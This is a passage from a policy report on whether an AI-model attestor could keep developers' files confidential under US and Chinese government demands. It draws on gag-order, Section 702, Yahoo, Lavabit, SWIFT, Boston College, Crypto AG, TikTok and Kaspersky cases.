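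Google could contest such an order, but the nonprofit couldn't, because it wouldn't know the order existed. The social network X has fought two gag orders, with different results. In January 2023, prosecutors investigating the 2020 election served the company, then called Twitter, with a warrant for Donald Trump's account data and a gag order. It handed over the data three days late, and the court fined it $350,000. The company had suggested telling only a representative of Trump. X Corp. (2024) complained in a filing to the Supreme Court that the appeals court had dismissed this compromise as "unworkable". The appeals court had also held that a judge could compel the data before considering the company's free-speech claim. The Supreme Court declined to review the gag order, according to Courthouse News' *Supreme Court snubs review of nondisclosure order in Trump Jan 6 inquiry*. Given this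 precedent, Google would have little chance of getting permission to tell the nonprofit's lawyer in confidence.

X won the second case in July 2025, when the same appeals court struck down a gag order that covered subpoenas prosecutors had not yet issued (Inside Privacy, 2025). Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, explains that a court's findings must match the range of subpoenas its order might cover. This limits blanket orders, but prosecutors can still get a gag order for one particular account. The *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Chris Coons and Mike Lee, would rewrite the section.

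Challenging the secrecy later is even harder. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* warns that the filings behind gag orders in grand jury cases will probably stay sealed, so the best time to object is when the court issues the order.

### Letters and directives

A senior FBI official, such as the head of a field office, can impose the gag on a national security letter without a judge's approval. The U.S. Code requires the official to certify that disclosure may endanger national security or cause another listed harm. The recipient may still consult a lawyer. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*, it can ask a federal court to set aside the letter if complying would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". It can also have a judge review the gag, in which case the government must apply to a court within 30 days. The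 judge examines the government's evidence privately if the government asks, so the recipient may have to argue against reasons it hasn't seen.

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence jointly issue Section 702 directives, and no judge reviews a directive before the recipient gets it. The *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* created the procedure for contesting one, and that procedure still applies to directives that stayed in force after the June lapse.

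The provider must assist "immediately" and in a way that protects the operation's secrecy, and the government pays for the help. A provider that objects can petition the surveillance court, where a judge has five days to dismiss a frivolous petition and 30 days to decide a serious one. The judge can set the directive aside only if it breaks the statute or is otherwise unlawful, so a promise of confidentiality to a developer wouldn't be enough to defeat it. Filing a petition doesn't suspend the directive. The losing side can appeal to a special Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

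This procedure has helped at least one company. In 2022, an unnamed business petitioned against a directive, and the surveillance court found that the business was not a "provider" and modified the directive (the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022)). The nonprofit could try arguing that it isn't a "provider" either. But the judges on appeal pointed out that Congress could update the definition (summarized in Haska (2024)), and Congress widened it two months after Haska's summary appeared.

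### Yahoo and Lavabit

Yahoo went further than a petition and refused to comply with directives it received in 2007 under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. The government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued mainly that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches. It also argued that the court had lost its power to enforce the directives when the law expired in February 2008.

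On 25 April 2008, the court rejected both arguments and ordered Yahoo to comply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court found that foreign intelligence collection was exempt from the usual warrant requirement and that the government's procedures protected Americans well enough. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay compliance until the appeal was decided. The court refused, so Yahoo began complying under threat of contempt (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*). Yahoo's general counsel later revealed that the government had threatened to fine the company $250,000 a day (WFAE's *U.S. Threatened To Fine Yahoo $250K A Day* (2014)).

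The Court of Review ruled against Yahoo in August 2008 and published a version of its opinion in January 2009 with the company's name blacked out. In June 2013, after the first Snowden leaks, Yahoo asked for more of the record to be made public, and the government released the briefs in September 2014. An attestor that contested a demand as hard as Yahoo did might have to wait six years to tell the developer about it, and the training logs would be worthless by then.

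Another company refused to comply with Section 702 directives in 2014 and also lost, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. In April 2024 at least two providers privately told the government they would stop complying if the law lapsed, the Press Herald reported days before Congress renewed it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center doubts that such a refusal would last long now. She said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge and has already reviewed the statute.

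Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, closed in 2013 over a demand for its encryption key. Investigators wanted data on one user, but the key could have opened the communications of all 400,000 customers, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that supported Lavabit in court. On 1 August a judge ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the key. He first supplied it on paper, and on 5 August the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided it in electronic form. Levison delivered a disk on 7 August and shut the service the same day (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*).

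Unlike Yahoo's customers in 2008, Levison's customers learned that something was wrong, but the government already had the key when the service closed. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014 without deciding whether the government may demand such keys, because Levison hadn't raised the legal objections in time (Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*).

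The nonprofit would gain even less by closing, because prosecutors want logs it already holds, and deleting them after a demand would be a crime. Closing would also leave every other developer without an attestor. Lavabit's single key is a more useful warning, because if the nonprofit encrypts all its clients' files with one key, an investigation of the Chinese developer could expose the American developer's files too.

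### The same demand in Beijing

Officers demanding the file from the Beijing institute need approval only from inside the security system. No judge reviews the demand beforehand, and a complaint to the agency or its superiors wouldn't stop the officers from taking the file.

The institute's prospects in court are poor. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits over acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs. The Supreme People's Court also bars lawsuits over steps that police and state security organs take under the Criminal Procedure Law, so officers could probably avoid a lawsuit by treating the matter as a criminal case.

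The Counter-Espionage Law offers one route to a judge. Anyone punished under it can ask for an official review within 60 days, and sue within 15 days of the result. The institute could refuse the demand, be punished and then challenge the punishment. A company in the United States does roughly the same when it risks contempt in order to appeal, except that the Chinese officers could have taken the file in the meantime. There is no known published judgment in which a Chinese court reviewed an intelligence agency's request for help.

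Chinese fines for refusal are small by American standards. The most the institute could be fined under the Data Security Law is less than a third of what the US government threatened to fine Yahoo per day. The Counter-Espionage Law allows a further fine of up to 30,000 yuan for obstruction. The threat of detention or prosecution is a stronger deterrent. American judges can also jail people who refuse, and can hold a witness who defies a grand jury for up to 18 months.

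The penalties for warning the developer are much harsher. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law sets five to ten years in prison for illegally supplying state secrets to anyone outside the country, and up to life in the most serious cases. Shi Tao, the journalist whose email details Yahoo gave to the Chinese authorities, received ten years for this offence after sending abroad official instructions to journalists about the anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. If those instructions were a state secret, an intelligence officer's visit to an AI attestor surely would be too.

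### What the published counts leave out

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives the latest official US figures. Section 702 targets rose by a fifth in 2025, to about 350,000. FISA orders that require probable cause had only 606 targets that year, of whom 557 were not US persons. The FBI issued roughly 8,900 to 11,200 national security letters a year from 2023 to 2025.

A Chinese developer could learn little about its own risk from these numbers. They don't show which companies received demands, or how many targets were Chinese or worked in AI. One target can be a whole organisation, so the developer and all its engineers might count as a single target. If the agencies collected the nonprofit inspectors' replies to a targeted engineer, the inspectors wouldn't count as targets. The report also omits grand jury subpoenas, ordinary warrants, export-control subpoenas and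 spying abroad under Executive Order 12333.

People sometimes learn they were under surveillance when prosecutors use the evidence against them in court. The US government gave notice of FISA evidence in six criminal proceedings in 2025, and none of that evidence came from Section 702. An engineer in Hangzhou who is never prosecuted will not receive such a notice.

An attestor under a gag order can publish the number of secret demands it receives only in wide bands. The U.S. Code's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* offers four formats, and the narrowest is an annual total in bands of 100, starting at 0–99. These bands suit a company with millions of users, but for an attestor with six clients, "0–99" could mean one demand or several about every client. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the government's refusal to let Twitter publish exact figures.

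The surveillance court's rulings can be more informative than the counts. The director of national intelligence must review significant rulings for publication within 180 days, but can redact them or, in some cases, release only a summary. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the government was almost two weeks past the deadline for one opinion.

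China's security agencies publish no comparable counts or rulings. Apple reports how many requests it receives from authorities in mainland China, but it doesn't separate intelligence agencies' requests from those of ordinary police.

### Would a warrant canary help?

A warrant canary is a regular public statement that an organization has received no secret demand. The organization stops publishing it when a demand arrives, so readers can infer that one has. The legal theory is that the US government can order someone to keep quiet but would struggle to make them publish a lie, because the First Amendment limits compelled speech. No American court is known to have tested this theory, and a judge might well decide that deliberately dropping the statement violates the gag order.

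Canaries have also been hard to interpret. Reddit dropped its canary from a report in 2016, and its chief executive said only that lawyers had advised against commenting either way. Riseup, an email provider for activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016 and did not explain until February 2017 that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, one about an extortion ring and the other about ransomware. In the meantime, its users could not tell whether the investigation involved them.

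An attestor's clients would have a similar problem. If the nonprofit's canary covered all of them, a demand about one would alarm them all. Separate canaries would identify the affected developer, but would also make it easier for a court to treat a missing statement as forbidden disclosure. Neither kind would reveal a warrant served on Google under a gag order, since the nonprofit could truthfully keep reporting that it had received nothing.

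Still, the nonprofit loses little by publishing a canary, so long as developers don't rely on it to warn them. A canary would be worthless in Beijing, because officers could tell the institute to keep publishing it, and staff who let it lapse might be prosecuted for revealing a state secret.

### How unequal are the two exposures?

There is decent evidence that independent courts make exposure to US demands quite different from exposure to Chinese ones. In January 2025 the surveillance court rejected an FBI application because the bureau hadn't shown probable cause that a foreign power was using each place it wanted to monitor. The next month it denied a proposed Section 702 certification on drug trafficking, and it did not approve one until April (ODNI (2026)). The US government also lost on the 2022 petition and against X in 2025. There is no known case of a similar defeat for a Chinese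 intelligence agency.

These safeguards mostly protect people other than the Chinese developer. Section 702's main limits cover US persons and people inside the United States, and most of the safeguards that persuaded the Court of Review in Yahoo's case also concerned Americans. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico from an American search. The Court of Review let Yahoo argue on behalf of its customers, but an attestor doing the same for a company in Hangzhou would have few constitutional rights to invoke.

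Foreigners get some protection. Analysts must write down a factual reason for each target, and officials must report mistaken targeting to the surveillance court, whatever the target's nationality. But the Chinese developer would never hear about a mistake, so it couldn't complain.

Which view is right depends on where the material is. The nonprofit's own rights protect the Chinese developer's logs in its office. Police need a warrant to search the office, and the nonprofit can contest a subpoena and tell the developer about it. The developer's nationality doesn't remove these protections. But the developer's engineers' emails have hardly any of them while Section 702 collection continues. The logs also lose the most useful protections if prosecutors can get the logs from Google under a gag order.

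The institute has almost no rights that it could enforce against state security, so its rights give the American developer's file in Beijing no such protection. Its promise to contest demands is therefore worth very little, though the same promise from the nonprofit is worth something. The Chinese developer might still discount the nonprofit's promise heavily, because the three Chinese banks lost in court despite their government's support.

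| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior review** | A judge for search warrants and individual FISA orders; yearly approval of the rules for Section 702; none for grand jury subpoenas or national security letters | Approval within the security system |
| **Appeal** | Federal courts or the surveillance court, though a provider may have to hand over data before its appeal ends | Complaint to the agency or its superiors; a possible lawsuit over a punishment, but no known ruling on an intelligence request |
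| **Secrecy** | Usually none for a grand jury subpoena to the nonprofit; gag orders on cloud hosts; secrecy attached to letters and directives | A standing duty, with no order needed |
| **Penalty** | Contempt fines, with $250,000 a day threatened against Yahoo; up to 18 months in custody for defying a grand jury | Fines of up to 500,000 yuan and 15 days' detention for refusal, or criminal charges; five to ten years or more for revealing state secrets abroad |
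| **Published record** | Yearly totals and some redacted rulings, sometimes late | No official counts or rulings |

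## Have governments forced intermediaries to break promises of confidentiality?

Yes, and two cases are well documented, both involving American orders. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, secretly gave the US Treasury payment data for nearly five years. Boston College, in Massachusetts, handed over interviews with former paramilitaries who had expected them to stay private until after their own deaths. The best-known Chinese cases are raids in 2023 on firms that gathered information for clients, but outsiders know much less about what the officers took.

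### SWIFT and the US Treasury

Banks usually arrange payments abroad by sending SWIFT messages, which name the payer and the payee. SWIFT carried 2.5 billion messages in 2005, of which 1.6 billion were for Europe, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators. SWIFT had one operating centre in Europe and one in the United States, and each kept a copy of every message for 124 days as a backup, so even messages between two European banks were stored in the United States.

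SWIFT promised its customers confidentiality, with the usual exception for legal demands. Its policy allowed it to disclose messages "as reasonably necessary to comply with a bona fide subpoena".

After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury began serving administrative subpoenas, which officials can issue without a judge's approval, on SWIFT's American centre. By 2006 SWIFT had received 64 and complied with all of them. The subpoenas covered any transactions that related, or might relate, to terrorism, across a list of countries and for periods of up to several weeks, and could include messages between two European banks.

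SWIFT chose to negotiate terms. It copied messages into a "black box", a separate database owned by the US government, where Treasury staff searched for what they wanted. SWIFT said it had obtained significant assurances about purpose, confidentiality and oversight. But the Article 29 Working Party objected that the Treasury could retrieve any message in the box that it considered necessary, and that SWIFT had deliberately not told the banks.

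SWIFT's overseers, the central banks of the Group of Ten rich countries, learned of the transfers during 2002 and decided that the matter fell outside their role. Many of them also thought that their own confidentiality agreements with SWIFT prevented them from telling the relevant authorities. An attestor's supervisory board could likewise know about a government demand for years while the developers heard nothing.

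Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) accused SWIFT of "substantial errors of judgement". The regulator thought SWIFT should have told European authorities at the start, so that governments could look for a solution. Two months later, the Working Party called the arrangement illegal and blamed SWIFT for storing a copy of everything in the United States, where subpoenas were foreseeable.

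None of this stopped the transfers. Belgium's prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, said the government would not take legal action to end them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. In December 2008 the Belgian regulator largely reversed itself. Its key finding, according to IAPP (2009), an association of privacy professionals, was that SWIFT had not seriously or repeatedly violated data protection law. The regulator also accepted that SWIFT had been obliged to obey lawful American subpoenas and had acted with due care, according to Swift (2008). An attestor's home regulator might likewise do little to help a developer whose secrets the attestor disclosed under a foreign order.

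By then SWIFT was moving its European traffic. SWIFT's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* announced a new centre in Switzerland, at a one-off cost of €150 million, so that messages sent within Europe would stay in Europe. The new system started on 1 January 2010, and the Treasury could no longer get copies of those messages in the United States.

### What the auditors of the EU-US agreement found

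The Treasury regained access to the European data through a treaty. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement between the EU and the United States, but accepted a revised one that took effect on 1 August 2010. Under this agreement, the Treasury sends each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks whether the request is as narrow as possible. If Europol approves, SWIFT must supply the data.

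Europol's checks on American data requests were weak at first. Statewatch's *EU police report shows holes in US data deal* (2011) quotes an inspection that found the requests, all of which Europol had approved, "too general and abstract" to evaluate properly. The Europol Joint Supervisory Body's *Europol JSB Inspection of the Implementation of the TFTP Agreement* (2015) judged the procedures sufficient by the fourth inspection, but still described "a massive, regular, data transfer" to the United States. It also noted a clear tension between keeping requests narrow and running a programme that depends on bulk data.

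The EU's data protection supervisor inspected next and found that Europol handled its checks well but relied on the Treasury's judgment of whether the data was necessary, because Europol had never seen the yearly analysis behind the requests (EDPS, 2019). No one confirmed that Europol and SWIFT had received the same request.

Outsiders have more control over what Treasury analysts do with the data afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), overseers appointed by SWIFT and the Commission checked all 29,807 searches made in the three years to November 2021, questioned 697 and blocked 114 for being too broad. The review team examined 20 searches itself and found no breach, but that sample is too small to prove much. Even if one search in twenty had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would contain no breaches more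 than a third of the time.

The Treasury still won't publish how much data it receives, arguing that terrorists could learn which kinds of message to avoid. Europol didn't know the amount, according to an early inspection quoted in Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*.

The agreement may also have covered only one of two routes to SWIFT's data. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested in 2013 that the National Security Agency was also accessing the data directly. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013), which passed by 280 votes to 254, deplored that no member state had investigated. In *Statement By Commissioner Malmström On The European Parliament's Resolution*, Malmström (2013) replied for the Commission that it had no indications of a violation but was still waiting for written assurances,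 and the agreement stayed in force.

SWIFT's customers benefited from the move because, since 2010, a published agreement with overseers who can block a search has governed their data, instead of a secret arrangement between the company and the Treasury. But the EU had to negotiate that agreement, and an attestor that moved its files might get worse terms if its host country had less bargaining power.

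### Boston College and the Belfast Project

In 2001 Boston College hired the journalist Ed Moloney to direct an oral history of the conflict in Northern Ireland. Former members of the Provisional IRA and other armed groups described what they had done, including crimes they could still be tried for.

The organisers first planned to keep interviews in Belfast as well as Boston, but decided that only the United States was safe. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, they replaced names with codes and put the interviews in the "Treasure Room" of the college's Burns Library. Only the librarian and Moloney were to have the key to the codes.

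Moloney's agreement with the college called for each interviewee to be guaranteed confidentiality "to the extent American law allows". The interviewees' own forms restricted access until death unless they consented. *Court upholds subpoena of confidential IRA interviews*, a case summary by Decisis, notes that these forms left out the legal limit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2011) cites a fax of May 2000 in which the college's librarian warned Moloney that he couldn't guarantee to protect the interviews from a court order.

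A college spokesman, Jack Dunn, told Inside Higher Ed that Moloney's contract stated the limits clearly and "superseded the subsequent donor agreements". That argument may be reasonable between the college and Moloney, but the interviewees had not signed his contract and had relied on the forms they were given.

In 2011 Britain used a legal assistance treaty to ask the United States for help investigating the killing of Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA had abducted and killed in 1972 as an alleged informer. One American subpoena demanded Boston College's interviews with two former IRA members, Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price, and a second demanded every interview with information about McConville's death. Letters Blogatory's *The First Circuit’s Belfast Project Decision* (2012) explains that the college handed over the Hughes interviews because its promise of confidentiality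 had expired when he died. The college asked a judge to quash the remaining demands.

The college and the researchers argued that the First Amendment protects confidential academic research, much as journalists say it protects their sources. But the Supreme Court had already refused, in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), to let reporters withhold their sources from a grand jury. In July 2012 the appeals court rejected the researchers' claim. It accepted that forcing disclosure might discourage research, but gave more weight to prosecuting crime. Judge Juan Torruella agreed reluctantly, believing that *Branzburg* left him no choice. State shield laws would not have helped, because they generally don't cover academics and don't apply in federal court, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

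An attestor would be in a weaker position still, since it could not easily present itself as a scholar or a reporter.

Contesting the relevance of individual interviews worked much better than claiming a privilege. The trial judge had ordered the release of 85 interviews under the second subpoena. The college appealed, and in 2013 the appeals court found that many of them contained nothing relevant and cut the number to 11, according to Justia's *United States v. Trs. of Boston College* (2013). That kept the other 74 from the British authorities. The US nonprofit could hope for a similar result if prosecutors in the chip case demanded the Chinese developer's whole file and only the training logs were relevant.

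The tapes led to very little in court. In 2014 police in Northern Ireland arrested Gerry Adams, then leader of the republican party Sinn Féin, and released him without charge after four days. Prosecutors did charge Ivor Bell, a former IRA commander, based on interviews they attributed to him. In 2019 a judge ruled those tapes too unreliable to use, and a jury acquitted Bell. By then the college had offered to return interviews to the people who gave them.

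Moving the tapes to America protected them from a British search warrant, but Britain could still request them under its legal assistance agreement with the United States. China has such an agreement too, so it could in principle request the American developer's file. The Justice Department can refuse requests that would harm American security, and would almost certainly refuse that one.

### The 2023 raids in China

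In the spring of 2023, Chinese officers visited three firms that handled sensitive information for clients. The authorities only partly explained the visits, and foreign commentators offered their own explanations for the rest.

**Mintz Group** is an American firm that investigates companies' backgrounds for investors and other clients. In March 2023 officers raided its Beijing office and detained five Chinese employees. China's foreign ministry said Mintz was suspected of illegal business operations. Beijing's statistics bureau later imposed penalties of about $1.5 million on the firm for conducting investigations for foreigners without a permit. Many commentators inferred that the real cause was research into forced labour in Xinjiang, but Chinese officials never said so. Mintz announced in March 2025 that all five employees were free.

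**Bain & Company**, an American management consultancy, confirmed in April 2023 that police had questioned staff in Shanghai. The officers also took computers and phones, according to press reports. Al Jazeera's *China probes Capvision in latest raid on foreign company* groups the visit with the other raids, but any connection is a guess because the authorities gave no public reason for the visit.

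**Capvision** ran an expert network, which arranges paid conversations between clients and specialists. Its case received by far the most publicity, because Chinese state television broadcast it on 8 May 2023. Officers had questioned staff and inspected items at its offices in Shanghai, Beijing, Suzhou and Shenzhen, according to Lau in the South China Morning Post. Gan and Liu of CNN add that officers searched office devices in Suzhou. Radio Free Asia's *China targets foreign-linked consultancy firm for ‘endangering national security’* reports that the Suzhou state security bureau acted with the city's market regulator and statistics bureau.

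Police told a provincial broadcaster that Capvision had paid people in fields such as defence and science large sums to obtain sensitive data illegally. A Shanghai state security officer commented on the firm's dealings with its experts in the national broadcast, translated in The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision*. The foreign ministry called the investigation "a normal law enforcement action", as quoted in VOA's *China Raids Offices of Business Consultancy Capvision*. The reported legal ground was narrower than the television coverage. *China strengthens enforcement under the Anti-Espionage Law*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, gives it as a failure to take precautions against espionage.

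Officials have not publicly accused any of the three firms of refusing to hand over a client's secrets. Their stated complaint against Capvision was that information had left China, whereas the Treasury wanted information from SWIFT. The raids are therefore weak evidence that Chinese agencies use intermediaries to collect foreign companies' secrets. Officers who searched Capvision's devices could presumably see who its clients were and what they had asked, but nobody outside the investigation has established what the officers copied or where it went.

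The raids are better evidence that the Beijing institute's ordinary work could trigger an espionage inquiry. The institute's inspectors would question Chinese engineers about advanced technology and send a verdict abroad, which looks much like Capvision's business.

Later cases were similar. In 2022 a Beijing court sentenced Ian Stones, a British consultant who had worked in China for decades, to five years in prison for illegally supplying intelligence abroad. China's foreign ministry confirmed the sentence in January 2024. Stones's family said it had not been allowed to see the legal documents. The same month, the Ministry of State Security said it had caught the head of an overseas consultancy spying for Britain's MI6. It published only the person's surname, Huang.

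In October 2025 China's commerce ministry barred organisations in the country from supplying data to TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they work. TechInsights had recently reported finding foreign components in Huawei's AI processors. The ministry accused the companies it listed that day of conduct such as helping foreign governments suppress Chinese businesses. The Huawei report may have prompted the ban, but that is only an inference. An attestor that failed a leading Chinese developer could plausibly face a similar ban.

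### Crypto AG needed no order

For decades, governments that distrusted both Washington and Moscow bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland. It supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They rigged the machines to let them read customers' messages.

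Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, two years after the firm was liquidated. A Swiss parliamentary committee then investigated what the government had known. According to the committee's summary, as translated in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the owners since 1993, used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications, and failed to inform the responsible minister. Swissinfo reports that the service later collaborated with the Americans.

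Customers had no legal order to contest, and most of Crypto's employees didn't know there was anything to refuse. With no order to trigger its removal, a warrant canary would have stayed in place for fifty years. A developer considering the Swiss foundation should therefore ask who funds it, who appoints its board, who wrote its inspection software and which courts have authority over it. Swiss law might keep foreign officials out of the foundation's office, but it can't make the foundation neutral if a foreign agency secretly runs it. Switzerland's own intelligence service may also prefer to share in the information that agency collects.

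### How often does this happen?

Nobody can calculate from cases like these how often intermediaries break their promises, because some breaches stay secret for years. A count of known cases in 2005 would have included SWIFT among the intermediaries that had kept their promises, although it had been obeying secret subpoenas for about four years. Crypto AG would also have looked trustworthy.

Each case became public for a reason that might not apply to an attestor. The Belfast demands came from a criminal investigation, so the college could fight them in open court. Chinese state television chose to publicise the Capvision case. The public learned about SWIFT and Crypto AG through leaks and journalism.

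However, accountants, law firms and cloud companies keep secrets for millions of clients, and security agencies probably never take an interest in most of those clients' files. If an attestor were a typical intermediary, its risk of being forced to disclose secrets in any given year would be small.

But an attestor that served every leading AI developer would resemble SWIFT more than a typical accountant. SWIFT had about 7,800 client institutions, according to the Belgian Privacy Commission, and the Treasury could obtain their payment records by subpoenaing that one organisation. A government could likewise get files from six or eight rival developers through a single attestor, which, unlike some international inspectorates, would have no immunity unless a treaty granted it.

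Developers can't expect to see what agencies have done, so they will have to judge an attestor largely by what the law permits agencies to do. Several governments have already barred technology companies because the law could force them to disclose information, without proof that they ever had.

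## Is legal exposure alone enough to make an intermediary unacceptable?

A developer could reject an attestor without any evidence that a government has ever made it disclose anything. The argument would run:

1. The rival's government has the legal power to make the attestor hand over the developer's file.
2. The attestor could not warn the developer.
3. The government would gain a great deal from the file.
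4. Therefore the developer can't rely on the attestor's promise of confidentiality.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because the premises describe what the government could do and why it might want to, but not how likely it is to do it. The developer needs another premise, either that a government in this position will probably act or that nobody should accept a promise that a government can secretly override. The known cases are too few and too unrepresentative to show what governments will probably do. A flat rule against such promises doesn't depend on that evidence, and American officials have applied something close to it to TikTok and Kaspersky.

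Both governments have the power described in the first premise, but the second premise applies much more to the Beijing institute than to the US nonprofit, which could often warn the developer. Because disclosures can be kept secret, a clean record offers almost no reassurance, but it isn't evidence of disclosure either.

How much the government would gain from the attestor's file depends on what the file contains and whether the government has an easier way to get the same material. An agency that can already hack the developer has less reason to send officers to the attestor, although TikTok made this argument in court and lost.

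### TikTok's outside inspector

In 2022 TikTok offered the US government a plan that relied on something like an attestor. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and its parent company, ByteDance, has large operations in China. Under the plan, known as Project Texas, the American cloud company Oracle would store Americans' data and inspect TikTok's source code. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, a separate subsidiary would also keep most personal data away from ByteDance, the government would have to approve the subsidiary's key managers, and officials could order a shutdown in certain circumstances.

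The government refused because some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance's executives would have kept control over the American business. Officials also doubted that anyone could check whether the company was complying. ByteDance had said its source code ran to 2 billion lines, about 40 times as many as Windows, and Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code didn't change (Complete Music Update (2024) quotes the official's declaration). The Justice Department (2024) argued that even a perfect review would miss some abuses, because staff could use ordinary features, such as the one for promoting chosen videos, on China's behalf. Tech.co's *TikTok Sending Personal US Data to China, Government Warns* quotes a filing that said outside monitors would also "lack insight into ByteDance's communications with PRC officials".

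Officials objected to the company under inspection, since Oracle was American. But an attestor's clients would have the same difficulty with the attestor. Even if they audited the Beijing institute's software and locks every month, they would not know whether officers had visited.

In 2024 Congress banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. In the litigation, the government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. It also had no information that the Chinese government had obtained American users' data, The Express Tribune reported. But the government relied on ByteDance's conduct as well as Chinese law. It told the court that ByteDance had censored content outside China at the Chinese government's demand, and Congress had seen press reports that ByteDance employees used TikTok data to track particular Americans'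 locations. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024, holding that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize".

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected TikTok's argument that China was unlikely to compel it to hand over data because China had more efficient ways to get the information. The Court said that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, and it found the government's inference that China might do so reasonable "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship with ByteDance".

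A developer should be careful about applying this reasoning to an attestor. The Court decided that Congress was entitled to act on the risk, not that China would probably make the demand. A developer has no legislature to defer to, so it has to estimate that likelihood itself. The Court also called its holding narrow and tied it to TikTok's scale, its susceptibility to Chinese control and the amount of sensitive data it collected. An attestor with six clients has nothing like that scale, although one of its files might be more valuable to an intelligence agency than the viewing habits of a million users.

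### What the 2026 joint venture changed

In January 2026 ByteDance transferred much of TikTok's American business to a joint venture. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, finds that the venture largely follows Project Texas and that the key difference is ownership. ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, an announcement by Silver Lake, one of the new investors. The 2024 law treats a company as foreign-controlled once owners from an adversary country hold 20%. Silver Lake, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each. Oracle stores the data and helps review the code, much as it would have under the rejected Project Texas plan. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm, which the venture retrains on American data.

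American officials then accepted the kind of assurance they had earlier refused. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the new version of TikTok no longer posed the risk that led to the app's 2022 ban from government devices. The office relied on statements in a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. In *Rescission of M-23-13*, Vought (2026) told federal agencies on 10 August that they could use the app on those devices.

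Some people still object to the TikTok arrangement. The *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that ByteDance can still take Americans' data through a continuing "operational relationship" that the 2024 law was meant to end. The allegation is unproven and the original plaintiffs invested in TikTok's competitors, though a whistleblower has asked to join them. A House committee plans to question TikTok on 15 December about Chinese influence and data protection, according to Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper citing the news site The Information. By contrast, *Bytedance stories*, by Masnick, Bode and Gellis on the blog Techdirt, argues that the original alarm was baseless because Americans went on using the same app and ByteDance kept a stake.

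The TikTok sale reduced ByteDance's formal control, but ByteDance still supplies the algorithm and has the same duties under Chinese intelligence law as it had in 2022. Exposure to Chinese law therefore can't by itself explain why officials found the earlier arrangement intolerable and the later one acceptable. The administration judging the risk changed as well as the ownership, so an attestor that satisfied one administration might not satisfy the next.

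The sale also moved the data closer to the US government. Lin, a former technology fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, notes that Oracle has dozens of contracts with the National Security Agency and the defence and homeland security departments. Those ties may reassure an American regulator, but a Chinese developer would hardly accept Oracle as a neutral inspector.

### Kaspersky's servers in Zurich

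Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tried to overcome suspicion by moving the processing of many customers' data to Zurich and opening its source code to outside reviewers. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) acknowledges that Kaspersky kept threat data from North American users on Swiss servers. But the company did much of its development in Russia, and employees there had technical access to the systems that served Americans. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. It offered to change its American staffing and operations, but the bureau thought this would achieve little while the ties to Russia remained. Kaspersky's leaders could also rewrite its internal rules on data at any time.

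The published decision is based on what Russia could do with Kaspersky and cites no occasion when Russia had done it. But legal exposure was only part of the case. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer and receives constant updates, so Russia could have used it to copy files or install malware. The bureau exempted Kaspersky's training, consulting and threat reports where these were purely informational. These services gave the company no access to customers' machines, and it could go on selling them although it was subject to the same Russian laws. Kaspersky still began closing its American business in July 2024 (International Trade Insights (2024)).

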